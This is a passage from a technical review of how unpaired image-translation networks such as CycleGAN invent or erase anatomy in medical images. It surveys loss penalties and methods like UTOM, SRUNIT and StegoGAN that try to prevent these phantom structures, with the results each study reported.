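In *Improving Realism in Abdominal Ultrasound Simulation* (2025), Vitale, Orlando and colleagues report phantom structures in their earlier work on ultrasound simulators for training doctors. The simulators use a physics program to turn CT scans into crude ultrasound images and a CycleGAN to make those images look real. The earlier CycleGAN drew organs where none belonged and removed parts of real ones, including the liver, kidneys and aorta.

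Misaligned training pairs cannot explain a misplaced organ here, because no real ultrasound image matches a simulated one and so there were no pairs. Missing information may explain errors in fine texture, but not a misplaced organ, because the position of each organ was known from the CT scan and visible in the source image. Unpaired training is therefore the likely cause, although there was no paired network for comparison.

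Some of the errors came from the shape of the picture. An ultrasound image is a fan on a blank background, and CycleGAN redrew the edges of the fan, sometimes cutting off an organ or adding tissue outside it. Vitale and colleagues unrolled the fan into a rectangle, which removed the background and these errors with it. They also trained a network S to outline the organs, and added the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{sg} = -\sum S(x)\log S(F(G(x)))$$

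which penalises differences between the organs in the simulated image and those in its reconstruction. It does not examine G(x) directly, so a hidden signal could in principle satisfy this loss too.

The average overlap with the correct organs still rose, from 0.59 for a standard CycleGAN to 0.68, in 16 test images that the researchers outlined by hand. Overlap rose from 0.75 to 0.84 for the liver and from 0.89 to 0.93 for the kidney. Sixteen ultrasound experts also preferred the new version's anatomy in about four out of five comparisons. But phantom structures remained around organs that S had not learned to outline, such as the stomach and pancreas. All the real scans came from healthy volunteers, so the study does not show whether the method would preserve a tumour.

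Newer unpaired methods produced similar errors. CUT produced a bright artefact in the liver and a dark tube in the kidney. UVCGANv2, a more modern cycle-consistent network, shrank the gallbladder and distorted the kidneys, and a diffusion model called UNSB added dark shapes to the kidney. The generator's architecture also affected the errors. A version without skip connections in its narrowest layers added bright spots, which Vitale and colleagues attribute to anatomical detail lost in those layers.

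### Where unpaired translation held up

The best large-scale result for CycleGAN comes from liver disease. In *A large-scale internal validation study of unsupervised virtual trichrome staining technologies*, Levy, Azizgolshani and colleagues (2020) converted H&E slides from 287 biopsies into trichrome, which pathologists use to judge scarring. Four pathologists graded the scarring from 0 to 4 on the real and virtual slides, at least two weeks apart. The correlation between the grades was 0.86, slightly below Levy and colleagues' preliminary cutoff of 0.9. The virtual grades predicted end-stage liver disease about as well as the real ones. Each one-grade increase was associated with roughly double the risk, with a hazard ratio of 2.02 on virtual slides and 2.06 on real ones.

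Several features of this task favoured CycleGAN. De Haan and colleagues had found trichrome the easiest of their three stains. The scarring grade describes a whole biopsy, so a few small errors may not change it. The training images in both stains came from the same 20 biopsies, so the two collections had nearly the same mix of disease, which avoided the forced errors that Cohen and colleagues had produced. A pathologist also chose the final network by comparing its output with the real trichrome slides of two biopsies, so paired slides influenced the choice of network even though the loss never used them.

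*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* also reports success with CycleGAN, finding its virtual H&E images diagnostically equivalent to real ones. However, the test covered only seven biopsies, and the training slides again came in matching pairs. A later skin cancer study with the same kind of microscope, *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology*, had precisely aligned images and used pix2pix instead.

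Matched images of the same tissue before and after staining are not always available. *DeepDOF-SE* describes a microscope for fresh, unsliced tissue. Its developers used CycleGAN because it is difficult to capture the same plane again after standard staining. Results can be less reliable at the level of single cells. In *Dual-Modal Autofluorescence Microscopy for CycleGAN-Based H&E-like Image Generation in Liver Tissue*, the virtual liver slides looked like H&E overall, but their nuclei were only approximately in the right places, and some cavities were less visible than in the real slides.

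A good result for one CycleGAN may not hold for another. *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer* found that changing only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, produced translations that all looked convincing but differed from one another and from real stains.

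## Penalties that compare the output with its own source (2018 to 2026)

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Unpaired Brain MR-to-CT Synthesis using a Structure-Constrained CycleGAN*, trained a CycleGAN to turn MRI scans of the head into CT scans. In one example, the reconstructed MRI was almost identical to the original, but the skull in the synthetic CT scan clearly differed from the patient's real one. They attributed this to the lack of a direct constraint between input and output, and added one.

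Such a source-comparison penalty is a loss term that examines x and G(x) together, which the cycle loss never does. Most versions fit the pattern

$$\mathcal{L}_{source}(G) = \mathbb{E}_x\, d\big(T_X(x),\ T_Y(G(x))\big)$$

where T_X and T_Y extract whatever the translation should leave unchanged, such as the outlines of organs, and d measures the difference. A matching term usually covers F. The simplest choice is to compare the images themselves, pixel by pixel. That gives the identity loss that Moriakov and colleagues analysed, which penalises correct changes along with false ones. A better T ignores the normal differences between the domains but still changes when a phantom appears. Any phantom that leaves T unchanged is free, and any correct change that alters T counts as an error.

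These penalties can distinguish between translations that the CycleGAN loss scores equally. In the earlier example with single numbers, 10 + 2x and 10 − 2x both had a perfect CycleGAN loss. But the correlation between input and output is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so even a small penalty on low correlation is enough to select the first, which is correct.

### Structural similarity

Pfeiffer, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Generating large labeled data sets for laparoscopic image processing tasks*, wanted training images for a network that outlines the liver during keyhole surgery. They rendered simple computer scenes, in which the position of every organ is known, and translated them into realistic video frames using a method based on MUNIT, which separates an image's content from its style. The translation networks sometimes added a gallbladder where there should only have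 been liver, or replaced liver with fat.

Pfeiffer and colleagues thought the choice of views was partly to blame for the added gallbladders. The simulated camera was placed at random, which produced more close-ups of the liver than the real videos contained. The discriminator therefore discouraged close-ups, and the generator made them look more typical by adding a gallbladder. Cohen and colleagues had deliberately caused the same error with tumours, but here the mismatch was in the camera views.

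Their remedy was a penalty based on the structural similarity index, SSIM. For two small windows x and y, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

where μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σ_xy the covariance between the two, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the usual loss is 1 minus the score. Pfeiffer and colleagues used a multi-scale version, which repeats the comparison at coarser resolutions to cover large shapes as well as fine detail. They applied it to the average of the colour channels, so that a bright gallbladder had to stay bright and dark regions had to stay dark, while the hue could change.

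In the examples Pfeiffer and colleagues published, the networks add and remove details without the penalty and preserve them with it. They did not count these errors, but they did test the translated images as training data. A liver-outlining network trained only on hand-labelled real frames scored an overlap of 0.25 on 13 operations of another type, while one trained first on the translated images and then on the real frames scored 0.77. The penalty's share of this gain is unknown because they had also added noise to suppress hidden signals and had no comparison set made without the penalty.

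A phantom that differs from its surroundings only in hue does not affect this penalty. The penalty is also appropriate only when bright regions of the source should be bright in the target. If the correct translation inverts the brightness, so that G(x) = 1 − x, the covariance is −σ² and the second factor falls to almost −1, its minimum. Autofluorescence images show glowing tissue on a black background, while H&E images show dark tissue on white, so SSIM would heavily penalise a correct translation between them.

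Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *High‐Throughput, Label‐Free and Slide‐Free Histological Imaging*, seemed to have a more suitable task. Their ultraviolet microscope images fresh tissue without slicing it, and nuclei appear dark, as they do in H&E. They trained a CycleGAN with a cycle weight of 10 and added

$$\mathcal{L}_{SSIM}(G,F) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x[\text{SSIM}(x, G(x))] + 1 - \mathbb{E}_y[\text{SSIM}(y, F(y))]$$

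with a weight of 2. But blood vessels, the fluid-filled ventricles of the brain and the gaps between cells are also dark in these images, and the network sometimes coloured them purple, like nuclei. Empty spaces are pale in an H&E slide. Translating them correctly means turning dark into light, which lowers the SSIM, whereas a false nucleus keeps the region dark. In this case the penalty favours the phantom.

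Zhang and colleagues concluded that their network still learned more from brightness than from structure. As a workaround, they used a separate classifier to pick out the nuclei before translation. It had difficulty with the intricate tubules and vessels of fresh kidney, where some staining errors remained. They suggested that a saliency constraint might help.

### Brightness masks

A saliency constraint compares only where the content is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised content-preserving transformation for optical microscopy*, introduced it in a method called UTOM. Microscope images usually have an even background, black in fluorescence and white in a stained slide, so a brightness threshold can separate it from the specimen. UTOM adds this loss to CycleGAN:

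$$\mathcal{L}_{sc}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_x\|T_\alpha(x) - T_\beta(G(x))\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|T_\beta(y) - T_\alpha(F(y))\|_1$$

$$T_\alpha(x) = \text{sigmoid}[100(x - \alpha)]$$

The factor of 100 makes the sigmoid so steep that T_α is nearly 0 below the threshold α and nearly 1 above it. T_β does the same for the target domain with its own threshold β. If the target background is white, T_β is 1 minus the sigmoid, so that the specimen is still nearly 1 and the background nearly 0. Li and colleagues set each threshold by hand, halfway between the average brightness of a background region and that of a foreground region.

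Suppose both domains are fluorescence images with brightness from 0 to 1, a background of 0.1 and nuclei of 0.7, so both thresholds are 0.4. If the generator adds a nucleus of normal brightness to 300 background pixels, the mask value at each pixel rises from sigmoid(−30), practically 0, to sigmoid(30), practically 1. The penalty summed over these pixels is 300. If the phantom's brightness is only 0.3, it is still three times as bright as the background and easy to see, but its mask value is sigmoid(−10), or 0.000045. The total penalty is then 0.014, about 22,000 times smaller than for the brighter phantom.

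The penalty can also miss a phantom that appears where the source is already above the threshold, because the mask is 1 both before and after translation. In H&E, if the threshold is halfway between the values for glass and tissue, the mask outlines the tissue as a whole, so adding a dark nucleus inside pink tissue does not change it.

The steep sigmoid has another drawback. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is 25 at the threshold but about 10⁻¹¹ at a brightness of 0.7. The bright phantom adds a lot to the loss, but dimming it slightly barely lowers the loss, so the penalty does little to remove it. The penalty mainly affects pixels whose brightness is close to the threshold.

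Li and colleagues compared UTOM with other methods on several tasks, training each CycleGAN variant five times. One task was to convert autofluorescence images of bowel tissue into H&E-stained images, and three pathology experts judged whether the outputs preserved the content. Two other tasks were to restore sharpness lost along the microscope's depth axis and to predict fluorescent labels for nerve cells from unlabelled images. For these two, the table gives the SSIM between the output and the true image, with the relative error over the five runs.

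| Method | H&E staining | Restoring sharpness | Predicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | content distorted | 0.25 ± 75.7% | 0.76 ± 2.8% |
| CycleGAN with identity loss | content distorted | 0.70 ± 3.2% | 0.77 ± 1.6% |
| UTOM | content preserved | 0.71 ± 1.6% | 0.78 ± 0.5% |
| Network trained on pairs | not possible | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The very large error for plain CycleGAN on the sharpness task means that its five runs gave very different results, as expected if the loss has many good solutions. UTOM gave nearly the same result each time. The identity loss did almost as well on this task, where source and target images look alike, but it failed on H&E, where they look different. For the fluorescent labels, the masks made little difference. The paired network did much better, so the unlabelled images probably contained information that UTOM had not learned to use, although the two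 networks also differed in design.

The weight of UTOM's penalty decays exponentially towards zero during training, because Li and colleagues wanted the rough masks to put objects in the right places early on without disturbing the fine details later. By the end, the loss is that of an ordinary CycleGAN, so all the wrong solutions that Moriakov and colleagues described satisfy it perfectly again. The masks steer training towards a better solution before the penalty fades, but they do not penalize a phantom that appears afterwards.

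Soltani, Ojaghi and colleagues later tested UTOM on prostate tissue in *Prostate cancer histopathology using label-free multispectral deep-UV microscopy* (2022). Four pathologists reviewed 21 regions from five patients, each seeing a region with either real H&E or virtual H&E computed from ultraviolet images. On a scale from 1 to 3, the glands scored 2.60 in real images and 2.57 in virtual ones. Only the nuclei scored significantly worse in virtual images, at 2.32 compared with 2.57 in real ones. Soltani and colleagues attributed the lower score to unusual cells in a few inflamed regions, but it would also be consistent with a mask that outlines tissue better than nuclei. The real H&E came from neighbouring sections, so nobody could check the virtual nuclei one by one.

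A mask can target nuclei if the threshold separates them from the surrounding tissue. In *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this on autofluorescence images of breast tumours. They converted each image to greyscale, thresholded it at 170 and removed small specks from the mask. A second penalty compared x and G(x) using internal features of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs.

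The table shows how each penalty affected FID and a similar measure, KID. Lower is better for both.

| Penalties added to CycleGAN | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 0.0142 |
| Mask | 23.5 | 0.0114 |
| Features | 22.8 | 0.0107 |
| Both | 21.5 | 0.0090 |

Both penalties made the virtual images more typical of H&E, but these measures never compare an output with its own specimen, so they do not show whether the penalties prevented phantoms. Nuclei had nearly the same distributions of size and shape in virtual and real images, and five pathologists scored 82% of the virtual images at least as high as the real ones. But a network that left out one nucleus and drew a similar one elsewhere would do just as well on both tests. Sun, Ye and colleagues had stained the same sections after imaging them, so they could have compared individual nuclei directly.

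In at least one study, phantom nuclei appeared despite a mask. Park, Misra and colleagues imaged unstained heart cells with infrared light and translated the blurry results into sharp fluorescence images (*Unsupervised inter-domain transformation for virtually stained high-resolution mid-infrared photoacoustic microscopy*, 2024). A single network with the saliency constraint drew nuclei that the real fluorescence images did not contain, perhaps because a mask of the whole cell does not determine where the nucleus lies inside it. The phantoms disappeared when the task was divided between two networks, each with its own mask, so that one sharpened the image and the other added the colours. This two-step system also did better with masks than without them.

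### Neighbourhoods, edges and outlines

Brightness is a poor guide for translating MRI into CT. Dense bone is nearly black in an ordinary MRI scan and white in CT, so both SSIM and a simple threshold would resist the correct translation. Yang and colleagues instead used MIND, the modality independent neighbourhood descriptor, which specialists had developed for aligning scans of different types. It describes each point p in an image I by how much its surroundings resemble one another:

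$$F_p^{(\alpha)}(I) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{D(I, p, p+\alpha)}{V(I,p)}\right)$$

D is the sum of squared differences between the 7 by 7 pixel patch around p and a patch of the same size shifted by α. V estimates the local variance, and Z scales the largest value to 1. The shift α ranges over a 9 by 9 pixel area, so each point has 81 numbers. The penalty is the average absolute difference between these numbers in x and in G(x).

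Replacing I with aI + b multiplies both D and V by a², so their ratio stays the same even if a is negative. MIND is therefore unchanged when light and dark are completely reversed, but it changes if a boundary moves.

Yang and colleagues trained on 27 patients and tested on 15, with a weight of 5 for this penalty and 10 for the cycle loss. On all four accuracy measures, their method did significantly better than a plain CycleGAN and about as well as a CycleGAN trained on paired scans. They had also changed the training to use MRI and CT slices from similar positions in the head. That change alone significantly improved only one measure, the similarity around strong edges such as bone, so most of the remaining gain probably came from the penalty.

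The tolerance to contrast changes that makes MIND useful also means it can miss errors. If the generator makes a lesion brighter than the surrounding tissue when it should be darker, the outline stays the same and the descriptor barely changes. MIND can also penalise a correct boundary. Air is as dark as bone in MRI, so the border between a sinus and the surrounding bone may be invisible in the source, but it has to appear in the CT scan.

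*Cross-modality image synthesis from unpaired data using CycleGAN* (2018) compares edges instead, also for MRI and CT. It uses gradient correlation, another measure from image alignment, which in its usual form is

$$GC(x, G(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{NCC}(\partial_h x, \partial_h G(x)) + \text{NCC}(\partial_v x, \partial_v G(x))\big]$$

Here ∂_h and ∂_v are the changes in brightness between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels. NCC is the normalised cross-correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the loss grows as GC falls. According to Kaji and Kida, the penalty helped preserve the shapes of the hip around the femoral head and the adductor muscles. Unlike MIND, it depends on which side of each edge is brighter. If a bone is dark in the source and white in the output, its edges reverse, and a correct output lowers GC.

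Ultrasound-to-ultrasound translation avoids that problem. Sun, Li and Lee (2023), in *Constrained CycleGAN for Effective Generation of Ultrasound Sector Images*, translated the fan-shaped images used for the heart, which blur with depth and towards the sides, into images with the more even sharpness of a flat probe. They wanted to preserve speckle, the grainy pattern that software follows to measure how the heart wall moves. Their penalty rewards the correlation between input and output:

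$$\mathcal{L}_{cc}(G) = -\frac{\text{Cov}(x, G(x))}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_{G(x)}}$$

(The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign needed for training to raise the correlation.) They also added an identity loss after finding that their network changed the structures inside a test object, and this kept the structures the same. The two domains are similar enough for an identity loss to work, as in UTOM's sharpness task. The full method gave more accurate images of the test object than the methods it was compared with, and better estimates of heart motion, especially in deep regions.

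A correlation over the whole image changes little when a small phantom appears. Suppose an otherwise perfect copy contains a bright spot that covers 0.6% of the pixels and exceeds the correct values by two standard deviations. If the spot's position is unrelated to the rest of the image, the correlation falls only from 1 to about 0.988.

Comparing the outlines of organs gives a small structure more weight. Yang and colleagues describe another method from 2018 that trained one network to outline structures in MRI and another to do so in CT. Its penalty compares the known outline m(x) with the outline that the CT network S_Y finds in the output, which one can write as

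$$\mathcal{L}_{seg}(G) = -\mathbb{E}_x\sum m(x)\log S_Y(G(x))$$

where the sum runs over pixels and types of tissue. The loss that Vitale and colleagues used for simulated ultrasound checks the organs only after the return trip, but this one examines G(x) itself. An organ in the wrong place raises it directly, whatever its brightness. The disadvantage is that experts have to outline the structures in both domains beforehand, and Yang and colleagues chose MIND to avoid that work. A phantom of a type that the networks have not learned to outline also escapes.

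A helper network that trains together with the generator can create a further problem. Pfeiffer and colleagues considered a method in which an extra network predicts depth from the translated image. In their experience, this risks co-adaptation, in which the two networks adjust to each other instead of preserving the visible scene. An outlining network could similarly learn to extract organ positions from a hidden signal. Training it on real target images and then freezing it would prevent this mutual adjustment, but the generator could still learn to add faint patterns that mislead it, as adversarial examples mislead other fixed networks.

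### Matching patches and rotated images

CUT, the contrastive method from 2020, learns what to compare instead of using a fixed measure. It drops the return generator and the cycle loss. For each patch of the output, it asks whether the patch resembles the source patch from the same position more than it resembles other patches of the source. If v describes the output patch, v⁺ the matching source patch and v₁⁻, v₂⁻ and so on the other patches, the loss is

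$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot v^+/\tau)}{\exp(v\cdot v^+/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(v\cdot v_n^-/\tau)}$$

The dot product measures similarity, with 1 for a perfect match, and τ is 0.07. The generator's early layers, followed by a small extra network, produce the descriptions. Training can therefore produce features that identify a horse's leg and a zebra's leg as the same place, despite their different colours and textures.

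But the comparison is relative. Suppose an output patch has a similarity of 0.8 with its own source patch and 0.2 with each of 255 others. Its loss is 0.05. If a phantom reduces the first similarity to 0.7, the loss rises to 0.18, but this increase adds only 0.0005 to the average over 256 patches. The patch is still easy to match with its source because most of its content and surroundings have not changed. A phantom that covers many patches, or makes one resemble another part of the image, raises the loss much more. This is consistent with the small artefacts that CUT added to organs in the ultrasound study by Vitale and colleagues.

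GcGAN, a geometry-consistent network from 2019, also does without a return trip. It relies on the idea that rotating an image and then translating it should give the same result as translating it first. If f is a rotation by 90 degrees or a vertical flip, and G′ translates the transformed images, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{geo}(G, G') = \mathbb{E}_x\|G'(f(x)) - f(G(x))\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_x\|G(x) - f^{-1}(G'(f(x)))\|_1$$

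GcGAN's geometry-consistency penalty compares two outputs made from the same source, one of them from a rotated copy, so it only loosely counts as comparing an output with its source. It penalises a generator that always adds a tumour in the upper left corner, because that tumour does not rotate with the image, but it misses one that always adds a tumour beside the same ventricle, because that tumour rotates with the brain. A generator can also reverse light and dark, or swap healthy images with their diseased counterparts, without penalty as long as it does the same to the rotated image. Later tests counted the false objects that CUT and GcGAN added when the target domain contained a class that the source lacked.

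### How strong the penalty should be

The earlier example, with tumours in 50% of source images and 80% of target images, shows why the mask penalty's weight is hard to choose. The generators that added and removed tumours to match those shares altered 30% of the images in each direction. This lowered each adversarial loss by about 0.10 compared with the faithful pair, or 0.20 in total. Suppose each tumour covers 400 of an image's 65,536 pixels and a perfect mask registers all 400. The average mask penalty is then 0.3 × 0.0061 in each direction, or 0.0037 in total. It outweighs the gain from adding and removing tumours only if its weight is above about 55.

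At that weight, a faithful translation that has to alter the mask at just 1% of the pixels in each direction incurs a penalty of 1.1, over five times what the generator gained from the phantoms. The generator would then lower its loss by suppressing the correct changes, even if the output looked less like a real target image. These figures assume ideal discriminators, and CycleGAN's patch-based ones may give a different balance, but a penalty strong enough to stop small phantoms can still stop legitimate changes of contrast.

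A penalty works best as a supplement to balanced training data. When both collections have the same share of tumours, the faithful translation and the one that swaps healthy and diseased twins have the same CycleGAN loss. Any positive weight on the penalty then favours the faithful translation, provided that the penalty is sensitive to tumours and is smaller for the faithful translation. Proving that only the correct translation remains takes further assumptions, for example that each output feature depends on only a few source features (Jacobian sparsity).

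Adjusting a loss weight cannot recover information missing from the source image. The pathologists in the 2026 breast study noticed that the virtual cytoplasm was too uniform in some samples. Sun, Ye and colleagues explain that autofluorescence captures very little of the cytoplasm's contents. They propose adding other kinds of microscopy, which would change the source image rather than the loss. The mask could not have helped because it requires a feature visible in both domains.

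Some recent losses have similar names but do not compare the output with its source. Park, Misra and colleagues included an SSIM loss, but it compares x with the reconstruction F(G(x)), so a hidden signal could satisfy it. In the usual cycle loss, the L1 norm grows in proportion to each error, so large errors dominate. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) replaces this norm with a bounded function that is more sensitive to small errors, and reports a lower maximum error than the baseline. The new loss still measures only the reconstruction. Since a hidden signal helps F remove small errors, greater sensitivity to them could even encourage such a signal.

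In *Development of a SCGP-CGAN framework for bidirectional H&E–Masson's Trichrome Virtual Staining*, Du, Xi and colleagues (2026) train a network to convert mouse liver slides between H&E and trichrome. Its loss includes SSIM with a weight of 0.15, alongside terms for colour, style and perceived similarity. During training, these terms compare the output with real images of the target stain from nearby sections. Du and colleagues compare the output with its source only when they evaluate the finished network. Its average SSIM with the source was 0.983, against 0.924 for CycleGAN and 0.922 for CUT. Most of the improvement came with changes to the generator. Skip connections raised the score to 0.936, and an attention module, which strengthens selected features, raised it to 0.976.

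A network that returned the H&E image unchanged would score a perfect 1 on this test, even though trichrome should turn collagen blue, so a higher score is not always better. The test also doesn't measure whether the output has the right amount of blue. In some real trichrome images, the collagen had stained only weakly, perhaps because of the section's thickness or the staining batch, and the network coloured it more evenly. Du and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the collagen is easier to recognise. But an output with more blue than the real slide could lead pathologists to overestimate the scarring.

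## Penalties for objects that exist in only one domain (2021 to 2026)

Some phantom structures arise because the target images contain a kind of object that never appears in the source images. This cause calls for a more specific remedy than a source-comparison penalty. Wu and colleagues describe each domain by its set of semantic classes, such as river, road or tumour, and call a target class unmatchable if the source domain has no natural equivalent.

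They built a test around each of three examples. Maps carry place names, which aerial photographs do not show. Highways have no match if no source photograph shows one, and tumours have no match if every source scan is healthy. Place names differ from the other two because no choice of photographs would supply them, so neither balancing the collections nor learning weights can help if every available map has names printed on it.

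When no source image contains a given class of object, a model that matches the target distribution perfectly must wrongly add that object to at least as large a share of images as contain it in the target set. For example, if 60% of target scans show a tumour and all source scans show healthy brains, the model adds a tumour to 60% of the source scans.

### SRUNIT and unequal amounts of sky

An earlier method dealt with the milder case, in which both domains contain a class but in different amounts. In *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020) translated frames from Grand Theft Auto V into street photographs like those in Cityscapes. The game frames have more sky and the photographs have more trees, so existing networks turned patches of sky into foliage. Jia and colleagues call this semantics flipping.

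Their method, SRUNIT, which they presented at a conference in 2021, adds a loss to CUT, the method that matches patches of the output with patches of the source. Let h_k(x) be the description of image x that CUT learns at layer k of the generator, and let G_τ(x) be the translation of x after a small random disturbance τ to the features at that layer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\|h_k(x) - h_k(G_\tau(x))\|_2}{\|\tau\|_2}\right]$$

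averaged over five layers. To match the number of trees in the target set, a generator needs to convert only some of the sky, which means treating very similar patches of sky differently. The loss makes this expensive, because a slight disturbance must leave the content of the translation unchanged.

Jia and colleagues tested the outputs with a network that labels street scenes. When they translated label maps into photographs, the overlap between the network's labels and the true ones was 0.27 for SRUNIT, 0.23 for CUT and 0.21 for CycleGAN. On the game frames, SRUNIT's overlap was 0.23, higher than CUT's but slightly below CycleGAN's 0.24. They did not use FID for these comparisons because faithful translations should not match the target collection if the two domains contain different amounts of sky.

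SRUNIT makes inconsistent changes expensive, but it leaves the adversarial loss, and so the reward for drawing tumours, as it was.

### How StegoGAN separates the unmatchable features

Most researchers who studied CycleGAN's hidden signal tried to block it. Wu and colleagues observed that the signal carries exactly the information that the other domain cannot represent. StegoGAN, their extension of CycleGAN, moves this information from the pixels into a separate channel inside the network.

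They split each generator into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, G_e or F_e, turns an image into a grid of features, with many numbers at each position. The decoder, G_d or F_d, turns such a grid into an image of the other domain.

Training begins with the loop that starts from a target image y, for example a map with place names. The encoder of F produces the features z = F_e(y). A small network M, with three convolutional layers, then gives every number in z a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the information has no counterpart in the source domain. This grid of scores is the mask, and it splits the features into an unmatchable part and a matchable part:

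$$z_u = M(z) \odot z, \qquad z_m = (1 - M(z)) \odot z$$

Here ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its own score. The decoder of F receives only the matchable part, so it generates an aerial photograph x̂ = F_d(z_m) without the features the mask removed.

G then has to rebuild the map, names included. In CycleGAN, F would hide the names in the pixels of x̂. StegoGAN adds faint random noise ε to x̂, which destroys such a signal, and passes the unmatchable features straight to the decoder of G:

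$$\hat{y} = G_d\big(G_e(\hat{x} + \varepsilon) + z_u\big)$$

The cycle loss compares ŷ with y as usual. Because a faint pattern in x̂ no longer survives, training can lower this loss most easily when the mask puts the names into z_u.

The other loop starts from a source image x, here a photograph unrelated to the map y. StegoGAN translates it twice:

$$G^{+}(x) = G_d\big(G_e(x) + z_u\big), \qquad G(x) = G_d\big(G_e(x)\big)$$

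G⁺(x) is a map of the photographed place with the names from y added. G(x) is the same map without those names, made from the photograph alone. To complete the cycle, F translates G⁺(x) back into a photograph, again using only the features that M scores as matchable, so F has to remove the added names to recover x.

Two further losses keep the mask under control. Without any cost, M could mark everything as unmatchable and send the whole map through the open channel, and G would never learn to read a photograph. The mask-sparsity loss prevents this:

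$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mathbb{E}_y\|M(z)\|_{0.5} + \mathbb{E}_x\|M(z')\|_{0.5}$$

where z′ = F_e(G⁺(x)). The norm with the subscript 0.5 depends on the sum of the square roots of the scores. A hundred scores of 0.01 have square roots that add up to 10, while a single score of 1 contributes only 1. The loss therefore favours a few definite decisions over many vague ones.

The matchable-consistency loss makes the clean images agree with the others wherever the mask is low:

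$$\mathcal{L}_{match} = \mathbb{E}\,\|I(M(z)) \odot (G^{+}(x) - G(x))\| + \mathbb{E}\,\|I(M(z')) \odot (\hat{y} - G(\hat{x}))\|$$

The function I takes the highest score at each position, subtracts it from 1 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The output is close to 0 where the map y has a name and close to 1 elsewhere. The clean map must therefore look like the named map everywhere except under the names.

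After training, a user runs G alone on the source image to get the clean version. F, the mask, the noise and the borrowed features are needed only in training. The method requires no matched images, and nobody has to mark the place names or tumours.

### Why borrowed features remove the incentive to invent

In this benchmark, an ordinary GAN rewards its generator for inventing tumours. All the source brain scans are healthy, while 60% of the target scans show a tumour. A faithful generator adds no tumours, so an ideal discriminator gives any scan with a tumour a score of 1 and any scan without one a score of 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or about 0.29. The logarithmic adversarial loss is then −0.84, compared with −1.39 for a perfect match. This penalty of 0.55 is more than five times the 0.10 in the earlier example, where the tumour shares were 50% and 80%.

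In StegoGAN, the discriminator scores G⁺(x) instead of G(x). If the mask works, 60% of these images contain a tumour, because z_u comes from target scans, and 60% of those have one. The faithful generator can therefore reach −1.39 without inventing anything. If it also drew tumours of its own, the share would rise above 60% and the discriminator could use the excess to recognise generated scans, so training now discourages inventing tumours instead of encouraging it.

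The forced errors still occur in a sense, since images of healthy brains gain tumours during training. But these tumours come through a channel that is empty when the network is in use.

This reasoning assumes that a borrowed object looks natural in its new surroundings. Place names can go almost anywhere on a map, but a highway from another map will seldom connect to the local roads, and a tumour may appear in an unlikely part of the brain. A discriminator might still detect these mismatches. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters.

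### Results on maps and brain scans

The three test sets in the StegoGAN benchmark consist of matched pairs without the unmatchable class, so any place name, highway or tumour in the output is a phantom.

The place-name data come from the French national mapping agency, which publishes both aerial photographs and maps. Wu and colleagues trained on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps with names, and tested on 900 photographs whose true maps had no names. StegoGAN put 74.8% of pixels within five brightness levels of the true map, compared with 57.6% for CycleGAN. Within two levels, the figures were 66.1% and 15.1%. GcGAN, which compares translations of an image and its rotated copy, reached 54.5% on this stricter measure. These figures cover all errors in the map. Wu and colleagues did not count the invented names, but in their examples the names appear in the outputs of other methods and not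 in StegoGAN's.

The highway experiment used the Google maps and aerial photographs from the CycleGAN paper. The source set was always the same 548 photographs without highways. The target set was 548 maps, of which 0%, 25%, 45% or 65% showed a highway. The maximum was 65% because the original training data have only 356 maps with highways. At 0%, StegoGAN performed about as well as CycleGAN. As the share rose, CycleGAN and the four other rival methods drew more and more false highways, while StegoGAN's false-positive rate stayed at zero and its other scores remained stable. False highways were identified by colour, since these maps always show highways in the same orange, so the count would have missed a false road in any other colour.

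The brain-scan experiment follows the design of Cohen and colleagues. Its training set had 800 healthy source slices and 800 target slices, and 480 of the target slices had tumours. A slice counted as healthy if experts had marked no tumour pixels in it, and as tumorous if they had marked more than 1% of its pixels as tumour. The test set had 335 pairs of healthy slices, and an existing tumour detector was used to find phantom tumours in the outputs.

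Lower values are better in every column of the results table. RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the output and the true scan. DRIT, like MUNIT, separates an image's content from its style.

| Method | False tumour pixels per 10,000 | False positives per instance, per cent | RMSE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.9 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 89.8 |
| CUT | 17.0 | 23.0 | 39.8 | 103.9 |
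| DRIT | 18.5 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 123.4 |
| GcGAN | 24.7 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 61.9 |
| SRUNIT | 15.1 | 21.8 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| StegoGAN | 1.1 | 4.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 |

Each of the six per-instance rates corresponds to a whole number of the 335 test slices, so an instance appears to be one slice. If so, CycleGAN added a detectable tumour to 76 healthy slices and StegoGAN to 14. StegoGAN's phantoms were also smaller, covering about 0.3% of the image in an affected slice on average, compared with about 1% for CycleGAN. The number of false pixels therefore fell by a factor of twenty, while the number of affected slices fell by a factor of only about five.

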